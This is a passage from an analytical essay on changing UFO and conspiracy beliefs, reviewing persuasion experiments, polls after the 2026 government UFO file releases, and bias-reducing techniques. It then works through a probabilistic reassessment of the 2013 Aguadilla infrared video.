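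These results count against the idea that conspiracy believers ignore evidence they dislike, but they don't show that a few minutes of facts will usually convert someone. In the second 2026 experiment, 23 per cent of those who had the standard conversation and started above the midpoint of the scale finished below it, so most still thought their theory was more likely true than false. Both 2026 experiments measured belief straight after the conversation, so the 2024 study is the main evidence that the change lasts. People who take paid surveys may also be easier to persuade than someone who has spent thirty years investigating UFOs. In the first 2026 experiment, those who called their theory very important to them moved by 8 points.

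If the method changes minds mainly through facts, it should work much better for some UFO cases than for others. A model could show a believer in the Chilean craft the airliner's position minute by minute, but for Gimbal it could offer only the disputed arguments about glare and range.

Telling people what experts believe, without the reasons, seems to have little effect. In *Surveys on the Existence of Extraterrestrial Intelligent Life*, Eldadi, Tenenbaum and Loeb (2025) told people that 58 per cent of astrobiologists think intelligent aliens probably exist somewhere. Among the 5,106 who took in the figure, the share who said that such aliens "definitely" exist fell from 61 to 56 per cent, and about 95 per cent still thought they at least probably exist. Most of the experts agreed with the participants, so a slight loss of certainty seems about right, and there was little expert opinion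 to resist, though Eldadi and colleagues interpret the result as resistance. The question also concerned life elsewhere, not visits to Earth.

### UFO belief before and after the 2026 releases

The PURSUE releases were in some ways the opposite of a debunking, because the government published cases it could not explain. They don't seem to have made the public more inclined to believe in alien craft. Gallup's *Americans Still Skeptical That UFOs Are Aliens* (2026) is based on a telephone poll of about 1,200 adults in July, two months after the first release. Full results from Gallup allow a comparison with earlier years:

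| | 2019 | 2021 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some UFOs have been alien spacecraft | 33% | 41% | 37% |
| All have human or natural causes | 60% | 50% | 49% |
| No opinion | 7% | 9% | 13% |
| The government knows more about UFOs than it is telling | 68% | not asked | 78% |

The fall from 41 to 37 per cent is within the margin of error. With five years between the last two polls, belief could also have fallen and then risen again after May 2026 without anyone noticing.

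In a CBS News (2026) poll in early June, 29 per cent of people said the released files and videos made them more likely to believe aliens had visited, 14 per cent said less likely, and 57 per cent said they had no impact. Yet 51 per cent thought that UFO reports might sometimes be due to alien craft, the same share as in a CBS News poll in March 2021. The earlier poll was conducted by telephone and the later one online, so the two figures are not fully comparable. Some people could also have become more confident without changing their answer to a yes-or-no question.

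But people's reports of how far they have moved are unreliable, as the death-penalty experiments showed, and there is a hint of that here. Only 41 per cent of people had seen any of the videos. Among those who had, 40 per cent said the material made them more likely to believe, according to Coast to Coast AM's *New Poll Sheds Light on Americans' UFO Beliefs*. To reach 29 per cent overall, the figure among those who had seen none must have been

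(29 − 0.41 × 40) ÷ 0.59 ≈ 21 per cent

About a fifth of the people who had watched none of the videos said the government's release had made alien visits seem more likely. Some had presumably read about the files. Others may have been stating their existing views, or reacting to the fact that the government had released anything. *Closing the Information Gap in Unidentified Anomalous Phenomena (UAP) Studies* (2024) mentions research in which people viewed conspiracy theories in general more favourably after reputable politicians acknowledged UFOs.

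The wording of a poll question can affect the result more than a year of news. In November 2025, before the releases, YouGov found that 47 per cent of Americans thought aliens had definitely or probably visited the Earth, but only 30 per cent thought UFOs were probably alien ships or life forms. Comparing the 30 per cent with the 51 per cent from CBS could easily lead someone to report a surge in belief that never happened.

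### One video, alien visits and the debunker

A debunking can change what people think about a particular video, about alien visits in general, and about whoever published it. The experiments suggest that views about the video are by far the easiest to change.

Someone who accepts that one video shows an airliner has little reason to change their mind about alien visits if they think they have plenty of other evidence. If a believer starts with odds of 1 to 100 and counts ten videos as independent evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, the odds become 1,024 to 100, a probability of 91 per cent. Removing the debunked video lowers the odds to 512 to 100, or 84 per cent.

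If official investigators could fail to recognise an airliner, the other nine videos may also be weaker evidence than they seemed, and the believer should probably discount them. Reducing each of their ratios from 2 to 1.5 brings the probability down to 28 per cent. Most of the effect of a good debunking should therefore come from what people learn from it about similar cases, but they may not draw that lesson on their own. In the 2024 dialogues, belief in the theory under discussion fell by more than 12 points in both experiments, but belief in a list of 15 widespread conspiracy theories fell by only about 3 points.

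Trust seems to be harder to shift as well. *A media intervention applying debunking versus non-debunking content to combat vaccine misinformation* describes a Dutch trial in which older people watched either a video that corrected myths about vaccines or one that didn't. Those who saw the corrections had 2.44 times the other group's odds of rejecting the myth that vaccines cause autism, but only 1.14 times its odds of taking a more favourable view of the government's openness. If half the viewers would have given each answer without the corrections, those ratios would raise the shares to 71 and 53 per cent.

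American opinion about UFO secrecy fits this pattern. In 2024, after a Pentagon report had found no sign of alien life, more than 60 per cent of Americans still told YouGov that the government was concealing information about UFOs, and only 11 per cent thought it had told the public everything. The publication of hundreds of files in 2026 did not obviously reduce this suspicion, since 78 per cent told Gallup that July that the government knew more than it was saying. They were right in at least a modest sense, because black boxes cover parts of the display in many of the released videos. People can hold that view without believing that the government is hiding alien craft, and a debunker who treats the two beliefs as the same will be disputing a true claim.

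## How to weigh a contested video, with a worked case

A good debunking can change what people think about a video, but viewers may have to judge a new clip before anyone has published one. Psychologists have tested several ways for people to limit bias in their own judgement. Some seem to help, though nobody appears to have tried them on UFO footage.

### Safeguards that researchers have tested

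In 1984 Lord and Lepper repeated their 1979 death-penalty experiment with Elizabeth Preston and added two sets of instructions. They told some students to be as objective and unbiased as possible, and others to ask themselves at each step whether they would have rated a study the same way if it had produced the opposite result. The first group favoured the study that agreed with them about as much as students given no advice, but considering the opposite result largely removed the bias in the second group.

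The students again only reported how far their views had moved, and the instruction may have hinted at the answer the researchers wanted. The method can also backfire. In 2002 Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker asked people to think of ways a past event could have turned out differently. Those asked for ten saw the real outcome as more inevitable, apparently because they struggled to find so many. One or two good alternatives are probably better than a long list. For example, a sceptic reading AARO's GoFast analysis could ask whether they would accept such coarse readings if the answer had been 400 mph.

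Forensic scientists have studied how extra information about a case affects experts' judgments. In 2006 Itiel Dror and colleagues gave each of five fingerprint examiners a pair of prints that the examiner had matched years before, but said it was the pair the FBI had wrongly matched after the Madrid train bombings. Three now said the prints did not match and one could not decide, though five people is a tiny sample. In a study of 170 examiners published in 2015, those who declared a match had nearly always changed the features they had marked on the crime-scene print after seeing the suspect's. Some of these changes may have been proper corrections.

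Dror and colleagues recommend that fingerprint examiners study the crime-scene print alone, record a judgement, and only then see the suspect's print and log any changes. The evidence that context influences examiners is much stronger than the evidence that this procedure makes them more accurate. Still, someone watching a contested video can easily do the same by writing down what a blur looks like before reading the video's title or the pilot's account.

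Intelligence analysts learn a technique called analysis of competing hypotheses. The analyst draws a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence, marks where the evidence conflicts with a hypothesis, and prefers the hypothesis with the fewest conflicts. In a study published in 2019, Mandeep Dhami, Ian Belton and David Mandel randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use the technique or not. They found mixed evidence that it reduced confirmation bias, and it may have made the analysts' judgements less consistent and less accurate. Counting conflicts also ignores that evidence consistent with two hypotheses can be a hundred times more probable under one of them.

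In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design a test together. In the 1990s the sceptic Richard Wiseman and the parapsychologist Marilyn Schlitz tested whether people can sense that someone is watching them over a video link. They used the same laboratory and procedure, yet Schlitz found an effect and Wiseman did not. A later joint study found no effect for either of them. More recently, a panel of believers and sceptics agreed on how to repeat a famous experiment on seeing the future. In results published in 2023, participants guessed correctly in 49.89 per cent of almost 38,000 trials, where chance would give 50 per cent. The study of the six objects off Kuwait, which had both a believer and a sceptic among its authors, was a looser collaboration of this kind. Such projects are too few to show how often they settle an argument.

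### The procedure, and the pyramid video

The following steps combine these safeguards with the rules of probability. No experiment has tested them as a whole.

1. State which claim is at issue.
2. Settle whether the video is authentic separately from what it shows.
3. List the rival explanations, including camera effects and mistakes by the analysts.
4. Write down what would change your mind before looking further.
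5. Find limits for the object's range, speed and size.
6. Give each piece of evidence a range of likelihood ratios.
7. Discount evidence that is not independent.
8. Reach a conclusion, or leave the case open and say what would close it.

Many people skipped the second step with the Navy's "pyramid" video, which sailors filmed at night off southern California in July 2019. FOX 29's *Pyramid-shaped UFOs spotted by Navy may be the best* opened with the Pentagon's confirmation that the leaked footage was authentic, then described three pyramid-shaped UFOs hovering over the warship USS Russell. The Pentagon had not mentioned pyramids; according to The Debrief's *Pentagon Confirms Leaked UFO Images Are Authentic*, its spokesperson had confirmed only that Navy personnel took the pictures and that the UAP task force was examining them.

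Mick West soon argued that the triangles were out-of-focus lights that had taken the shape of an opening inside the night-vision device, and that some others in the clip were stars. In May 2022 Scott Bray, the deputy director of naval intelligence, gave Congress a similar account. He was "reasonably confident" that the triangles were drones and attributed their shape to light passing through night-vision goggles into a camera, according to The Independent's *US Intelligence officials show UFO footage in Congressional hearing*. The War Zone's *Congress’s Big Hearing On UFOs Was Remarkably Down To Earth* reported that ships' crews had seen small drones in the area. The U.S. Navy's *Navy 2019 West Coast video* (2022) says the Navy used data from other sightings to reclassify the objects.

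The explanation for the triangular shape is stronger than the identification of the objects as drones. If the equipment turned every small bright light into a triangle, the shape doesn't help distinguish a drone from an airliner or a star. The case for drones therefore rests on the other sightings, and the public has not seen most of that evidence.

### The Aguadilla video

On the evening of 25 April 2013, a US Customs and Border Protection aircraft filmed a small, warm object near the airport at Aguadilla, Puerto Rico. The infrared video shows it for just under three minutes. The object seems to race over the airport and nearby streets, plunge into the sea, come out again and split in two.

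The Scientific Coalition for UAP Studies (SCU), a private research group, published the best-known analysis, the 159-page *2013 Aguadilla Puerto Rico*, in 2015. Its six authors spent at least 1,000 hours on it. They concluded that the object hit the water at about 110 mph, averaged 83 mph under it, and divided into two parts as large as the original. They did not call it alien. They seriously considered a secret drone, but thought that no drone could do all this.

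AARO's *The Puerto Rico Object* (2025) argues that nothing in the video moved anomalously. AARO concludes that two objects drifted over land on the wind, but it has only moderate confidence that they were sky lanterns, small paper hot-air balloons that people release at celebrations.

The main question is therefore whether the object moved as SCU describes. Whether it was a lantern is a separate question, and so is who might have built a craft that could do these things.

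Both sides accept that the video is authentic. SCU obtained radar data showing a government aircraft at the times and positions printed on the video, which is good evidence against a hoax. One of its investigators also received an anonymous email whose writer correctly named the camera and the aircraft, and insisted that the object was "100% alien technology". The writer's knowledge of the equipment makes it more likely that they had worked with the agency, but is little evidence of an ability to recognise alien technology.

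Besides a fast craft, the possible explanations are lanterns, party balloons, birds and a drone. Parallax could make a slow object look fast, and a faint object could vanish because of cloud, distance, video compression or a background of similar temperature. The analysts could also have misjudged the object's distance.

In *The Aguadilla UFO Incident*, the pseudonymous engineer flarkey (2021), who has operated this type of camera on test flights, took the fourth step most explicitly. Before giving his results, he predicted that the object had moved as the wind did, in a roughly straight line at 15 to 20 mph from between north-east and east. Movement outside those limits at any time would refute his hypothesis. Someone who leans towards SCU's account might set an equally clear condition by agreeing to give up the claim that the object entered the water if a straight path over land fitted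 the whole video. Writing the condition down makes it harder to revise afterwards.

### Where the object was

SCU and flarkey agree that the position and distance displayed in the video are those of the ground or sea behind the object. The object could have been anywhere along the line of sight. SCU fixed its distance by reasoning that it must have been close to the surface, because it seemed to pass behind a tree and a telephone pole and then enter the water.

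Flarkey instead assumed that the object moved steadily. Video shot from a straight course isn't enough to work out the distance of a drifting object, but this aircraft flew in an arc round the airport, so its camera filmed the object from several sides. Flarkey drew the lines of sight from three moments in the video and found a straight path that crossed all of them. He then added 15 more lines, which also passed close to that path. The total later reached 51, all passing through a corridor 50 metres high, 50 metres wide and 1,100 metres long.

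| | Height | Speed | Path |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCU | Below 40 feet in the second half, then in and out of the sea | 40–120 mph | More than four miles, crossing the runway twice and going out to sea |
| flarkey | Falling from 1,001 to 689 feet | 15 mph | 1,160 metres in a straight line over land |
| AARO | About 656 feet | 8 mph | A straight line over land |
| A partner of AARO | 300–900 feet | 35–130 mph | Down to the surface of the sea |

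The partner in the last row thought the objects were a pair of marine birds. AARO rejected this because its reconstruction showed the objects moving in a straight line at wind speed, and because birds should have shown wings or a wingbeat. Still, one government analyst calculated speeds close to SCU's. This disagreement was not in the slides Kosloski showed the Senate in 2024.

SCU's speeds are what parallax would produce. In the 12 seconds after the object seemed to pass behind the tree, SCU measured 69 mph, towards the north-north-west. The ground behind the object was then about 4.3 kilometres from the aircraft. On flarkey's path, the object itself was about 3.2 kilometres away. The aircraft was flying south at about 230 mph, so a motionless object at that distance would have seemed to cross the ground northwards at

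230 × (4.3 − 3.2) ÷ 3.2 ≈ 79 mph

Allowing for a drift to the south-west at 15 mph reduces this to about 70 mph. The agreement means SCU could have measured the video correctly and still been wrong about the speed. It isn't independent evidence for flarkey's path, because both calculations start from the same lines of sight.

The shorter distance also implies a smaller object. SCU's estimate of 3 to 5 feet becomes roughly 2 to 4 feet, which would be consistent with a lantern.

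### The argument from two frames

SCU's most direct argument against a balloon is based on two neighbouring frames. The background is in the same place in both, but the object has moved 17 pixels, or about 0.025 degrees. SCU concluded that the aircraft's motion had contributed nothing to this shift. If so, a balloon drifting at 18 mph would have to be within 1,250 feet of the aircraft. The aircraft would have flown past anything that close, and the camera would have had to turn more than 60 degrees in about four seconds to follow it, but it turned only 8 degrees.

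The Metabunk thread *Aguadilla Infrared Footage of 'UFOs'* explains the mistake. The camera was turning just fast enough to keep the background still in the frame, so a nearer object would appear to move.

Flarkey's path allows a test of their explanation. It puts the object about 2,900 metres away at that moment, with the ground behind it about 5,000 metres away. The aircraft was moving across the line of sight at about 101 metres per second, and the video has 30 frames per second. The shift between frames should therefore be

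101 × (1/2,900 − 1/5,000) ÷ 30 ≈ 0.00049 radians, or 0.028 degrees

That is about 19 pixels, compared with the 17 that SCU measured. The path also implies camera bearings of 227 degrees at the start of SCU's four seconds and 219 degrees at the end, which match the display. Flarkey had fixed the path from three other moments, so it could easily have failed this test.

### The water and the split

If the object stayed over land, something other than entering the sea must have made it vanish. Flarkey blames video compression, which saves space by simplifying areas with little detail and can erase a small, faint object. AARO points to the aircraft's distance from the objects, which nearly tripled during the video, and to scattered cloud.

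AARO also suggests thermal crossover, a period around sunset when objects and their surroundings reach similar temperatures and are hard to tell apart in infrared. It says this can last up to two hours, and that the recording at 9:22 pm fell within two hours of sunset at 7:48 pm. But SCU puts sunset at 6:48 pm, which is correct for Aguadilla in late April. The recording therefore began more than two and a half hours after sunset, outside the two-hour limit AARO gives. AARO may have added an hour for daylight saving time, which Puerto Rico doesn't use. The other causes could still account for the disappearance.

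The apparent split happens about two and a half minutes into the video. SCU examined it frame by frame and compared it to a cell dividing. AARO thinks there were two objects all along and found that they were separately visible at about 30, 41 and 47 seconds. If AARO is right about those frames, there were already two objects before the apparent split, so one object didn't have to divide to produce it.

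The object's apparent passage behind a tree is harder to dismiss. It is visible in one of SCU's frames, missing eight frames later and visible again after another eight, and a tree stands where it could have hidden the object. AARO says its pixel analysis showed that the objects did not pass behind the utility pole, but it has not published that analysis. An object that repeatedly drops out of the picture will sometimes do so near a tree by chance, but nobody has yet measured how often that would happen with this one.

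### Evidence that adds less than it seems to

Flarkey, AARO, West and the retired Argentine Air Force officer Rubén Lianza all favour slow, wind-blown objects. They all worked from the same video, so their agreement helps rule out arithmetic errors but doesn't count as four separate pieces of evidence. SCU also cites three anonymous messages as support: an email to one of its investigators, a letter to The Black Vault and a YouTube comment. It suspected that one person wrote all three.

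Before the filming began, the pilot reportedly saw a pinkish light north-west of the airport, moving towards it. SCU got this account through an anonymous intermediary and a questionnaire that the intermediary passed to the pilot. A lantern there would have drifted away from the airport, so the light was probably something else, unless the reported direction is wrong.

A radar station about 90 miles away had also picked up 50 unidentified returns off the coast over 16 minutes, ending shortly before the aircraft took off. SCU treated each position as accurate to an eighth of a mile and calculated speeds of up to 1,700 mph. Flarkey found that a document SCU cites for this type of radar gives an accuracy of only one nautical mile in distance and one degree in direction. He set aside the first five returns, which were far from the rest, and used a line through the other 45 to calculate a drift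 of 19 mph with the wind.

Flarkey counts this as support for his explanation, but the radar target was already downwind of where his proposed path for the object begins. If both were drifting, they were different objects. A paper lantern would also be a very poor radar target at that distance. The returns are therefore weak evidence about the video for either side.

### Putting numbers on it

One hypothesis is that the object really flew fast, entered the sea and split. The alternative is that it was an ordinary object and the images are misleading. The prior should be the probability that the first hypothesis is true of this particular clip. Even someone certain that alien craft visit the Earth should expect most strange videos to show something else. For illustration, a generous viewer might start at odds of 1 to 100 and a sceptical one at 1 to 1,000,000.

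If SCU is right, we would expect the vanishing, the tree and the split. They are less probable with lanterns, but a faint image in a compressed video could produce all three, so they should not count as three independent pieces of evidence. The clip also became famous because it looked so odd. A combined ratio between 3 and 30 in SCU's favour seems reasonable.

The lines of sight, however, favor a slow object drifting with the wind over SCU's fast one. For nearly three minutes, the fast object would have had to stay in line between the aircraft and a slowly drifting point in the air, turning whenever the aircraft's own turn required it. Most routes a craft might take would produce lines of sight that don't fit any slow, straight path. Even if they did fit one, the direction of that path would fall within 10 degrees of the wind's by chance only about 1 time in 18.

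The match with the wind's speed is less convincing. The objects move at 8 mph in AARO's analysis and 15 mph in flarkey's, yet both speeds are supposed to match the wind. AARO's slides gave the wind speed as 3.6 metres per second (about 8 mph), and its later report gave 4.4 (about 10 mph). Balloon measurements from San Juan, 50 miles away, were consistent with anything from 12 to 18 mph at the relevant heights. The lines of sight might therefore favour a drifting object by as little as 10 to 1 or as much as 1,000 to 1.

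The table gives the probability that SCU's account is right. The ratios are judgements, so the pattern matters more than the exact percentages.

| Treatment of the evidence | Combined ratio | Starting at 1 to 100 | Starting at 1 to 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearances weak (3), lines of sight strong (1/1,000) | 0.003 | 0.003% | 3 in a billion |
| Appearances strong (30), lines of sight weak (1/10) | 3 | 3% | 3 in a million |
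| Appearances strong (30), lines of sight ignored | 30 | 23% | 0.003% |
| Object certainly near the surface, as SCU assumed | 10,000 | 99% | 1% |

The last row is based on the assumption that, if SCU's distances are correct, an ordinary object would have only a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing what SCU describes. This assumption largely determines the result. A generous viewer who accepts that the object passed behind the tree and touched the water will almost inevitably reach the extraordinary conclusion. If the same viewer leaves the distance open, the probability of that conclusion is 3 per cent or less.

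The sceptical viewer's estimate never goes above 1 per cent, but the viewer can still be open-minded. A rise from one in a million to 1 in 100 would be a 10,000-fold increase, and a good reason to pay for further investigation. A sceptic whose estimate did not change at all in that situation would be ignoring the evidence.

The last row isn't usable as it stands because it doesn't allow for a mistake about the distance. The observations of the tree and the water come from a blurred image, and analysts can be wrong about both.

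### Judging the analysts

Most people can't check a reconstruction of a camera's lines of sight, but they can see whether the analyst has published enough for others to check it. SCU published its frames, coordinates and reasoning in 2015, which let critics find the mistakes. Flarkey published his readings and a file that anyone can open in Google Earth. Other people then supplied more lines of sight, any of which could have failed to cross the path he proposed.

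AARO does worse by this standard, although it is probably right about the speed. It released a report and an animation of its reconstruction, but not the objects' coordinates or the margins of error. In 2025 SCU asked for these and for the analysis of the utility pole. According to SCU's statement, reproduced in *Aguadilla Infrared Footage of 'UFOs'*, AARO replied that it was not currently prepared to answer but might do so in a later report. A forum member objected that other people had already reconstructed the path many times. SCU's request was still fair, because those reconstructions can't show how AARO reached its conclusion.

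A prediction is more impressive if its author had a real chance of being wrong. Flarkey stated his in advance, but Lianza had already proposed wind-blown lanterns, so Flarkey had some idea of what he would find. His result of 14.999 mph was also just below his predicted range. The miss hardly matters, but a determined critic could call it a failure under Flarkey's own rule.

Admissions of error are especially informative when they go against the interests of the people making them. SCU's board asked members who had not worked on the 2015 report to re-examine the case. *Revisiting the Aguadilla Trans-medium UAP* (Buettner, Cai and Pierson, 2026), a set of slides dated July 2026, says that the original report never mentioned video compression, and that the disturbance in the water doesn't match the physics of an object going in, because there is a wake but no wave in front. The 2015 report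 had noted that the splash trailed behind the object, but took this as a sign of an extraordinarily clean entry.

Buettner and colleagues have also made a simulated warm target appear to go into the water. Their work is unfinished, and they have not endorsed the lantern explanation. They consulted West, flarkey and an AARO scientist, built their own tools, and plan to compare the explanations using the analysts' table of competing hypotheses. That table has a poor record in trials, so the simulations will probably be more useful.

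In another case, an SCU researcher acknowledged that flarkey had correctly identified the object in a Connecticut video as an aircraft. Critics in *Aguadilla Infrared Footage of 'UFOs'* complained that the original claim had been on television, while the correction appeared only in slides on the researcher's website. Their complaint about publicity is fair, but if critics treat every correction as proof that a group isn't serious, the group has a reason to stop making corrections.

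### What to conclude and what to leave open

The evidence is good enough to conclude that the video is authentic and that SCU's account of the object's motion is probably wrong. The second conclusion would need revising if the military radar beside the runway had tracked a fast object near the ground, but the Air Force refused to release the radar data. An analysis showing that the object must have passed behind the tree would also reopen the question.

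The question of whether the objects were lanterns should stay open. Lanterns fit the drift and the size, and SCU itself estimated that the object's centre was about 20 degrees Fahrenheit warmer than the air, which suits a flame better than a party balloon. But one of AARO's partners preferred foil balloons and suggested they were reflecting moonlight. AARO replied that an infrared sensor was unlikely to detect the reflected moonlight.

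Local businesses told AARO that hotels in the area commonly release lanterns at celebrations, and flarkey reports that a hotel a few miles north-east of the airfield told Lianza much the same. Neither account identifies a release on Thursday, 25 April 2013. A dated photograph of two lanterns leaving a beach upwind of the airport that evening would strengthen the lantern explanation more than another reconstruction of the same video.
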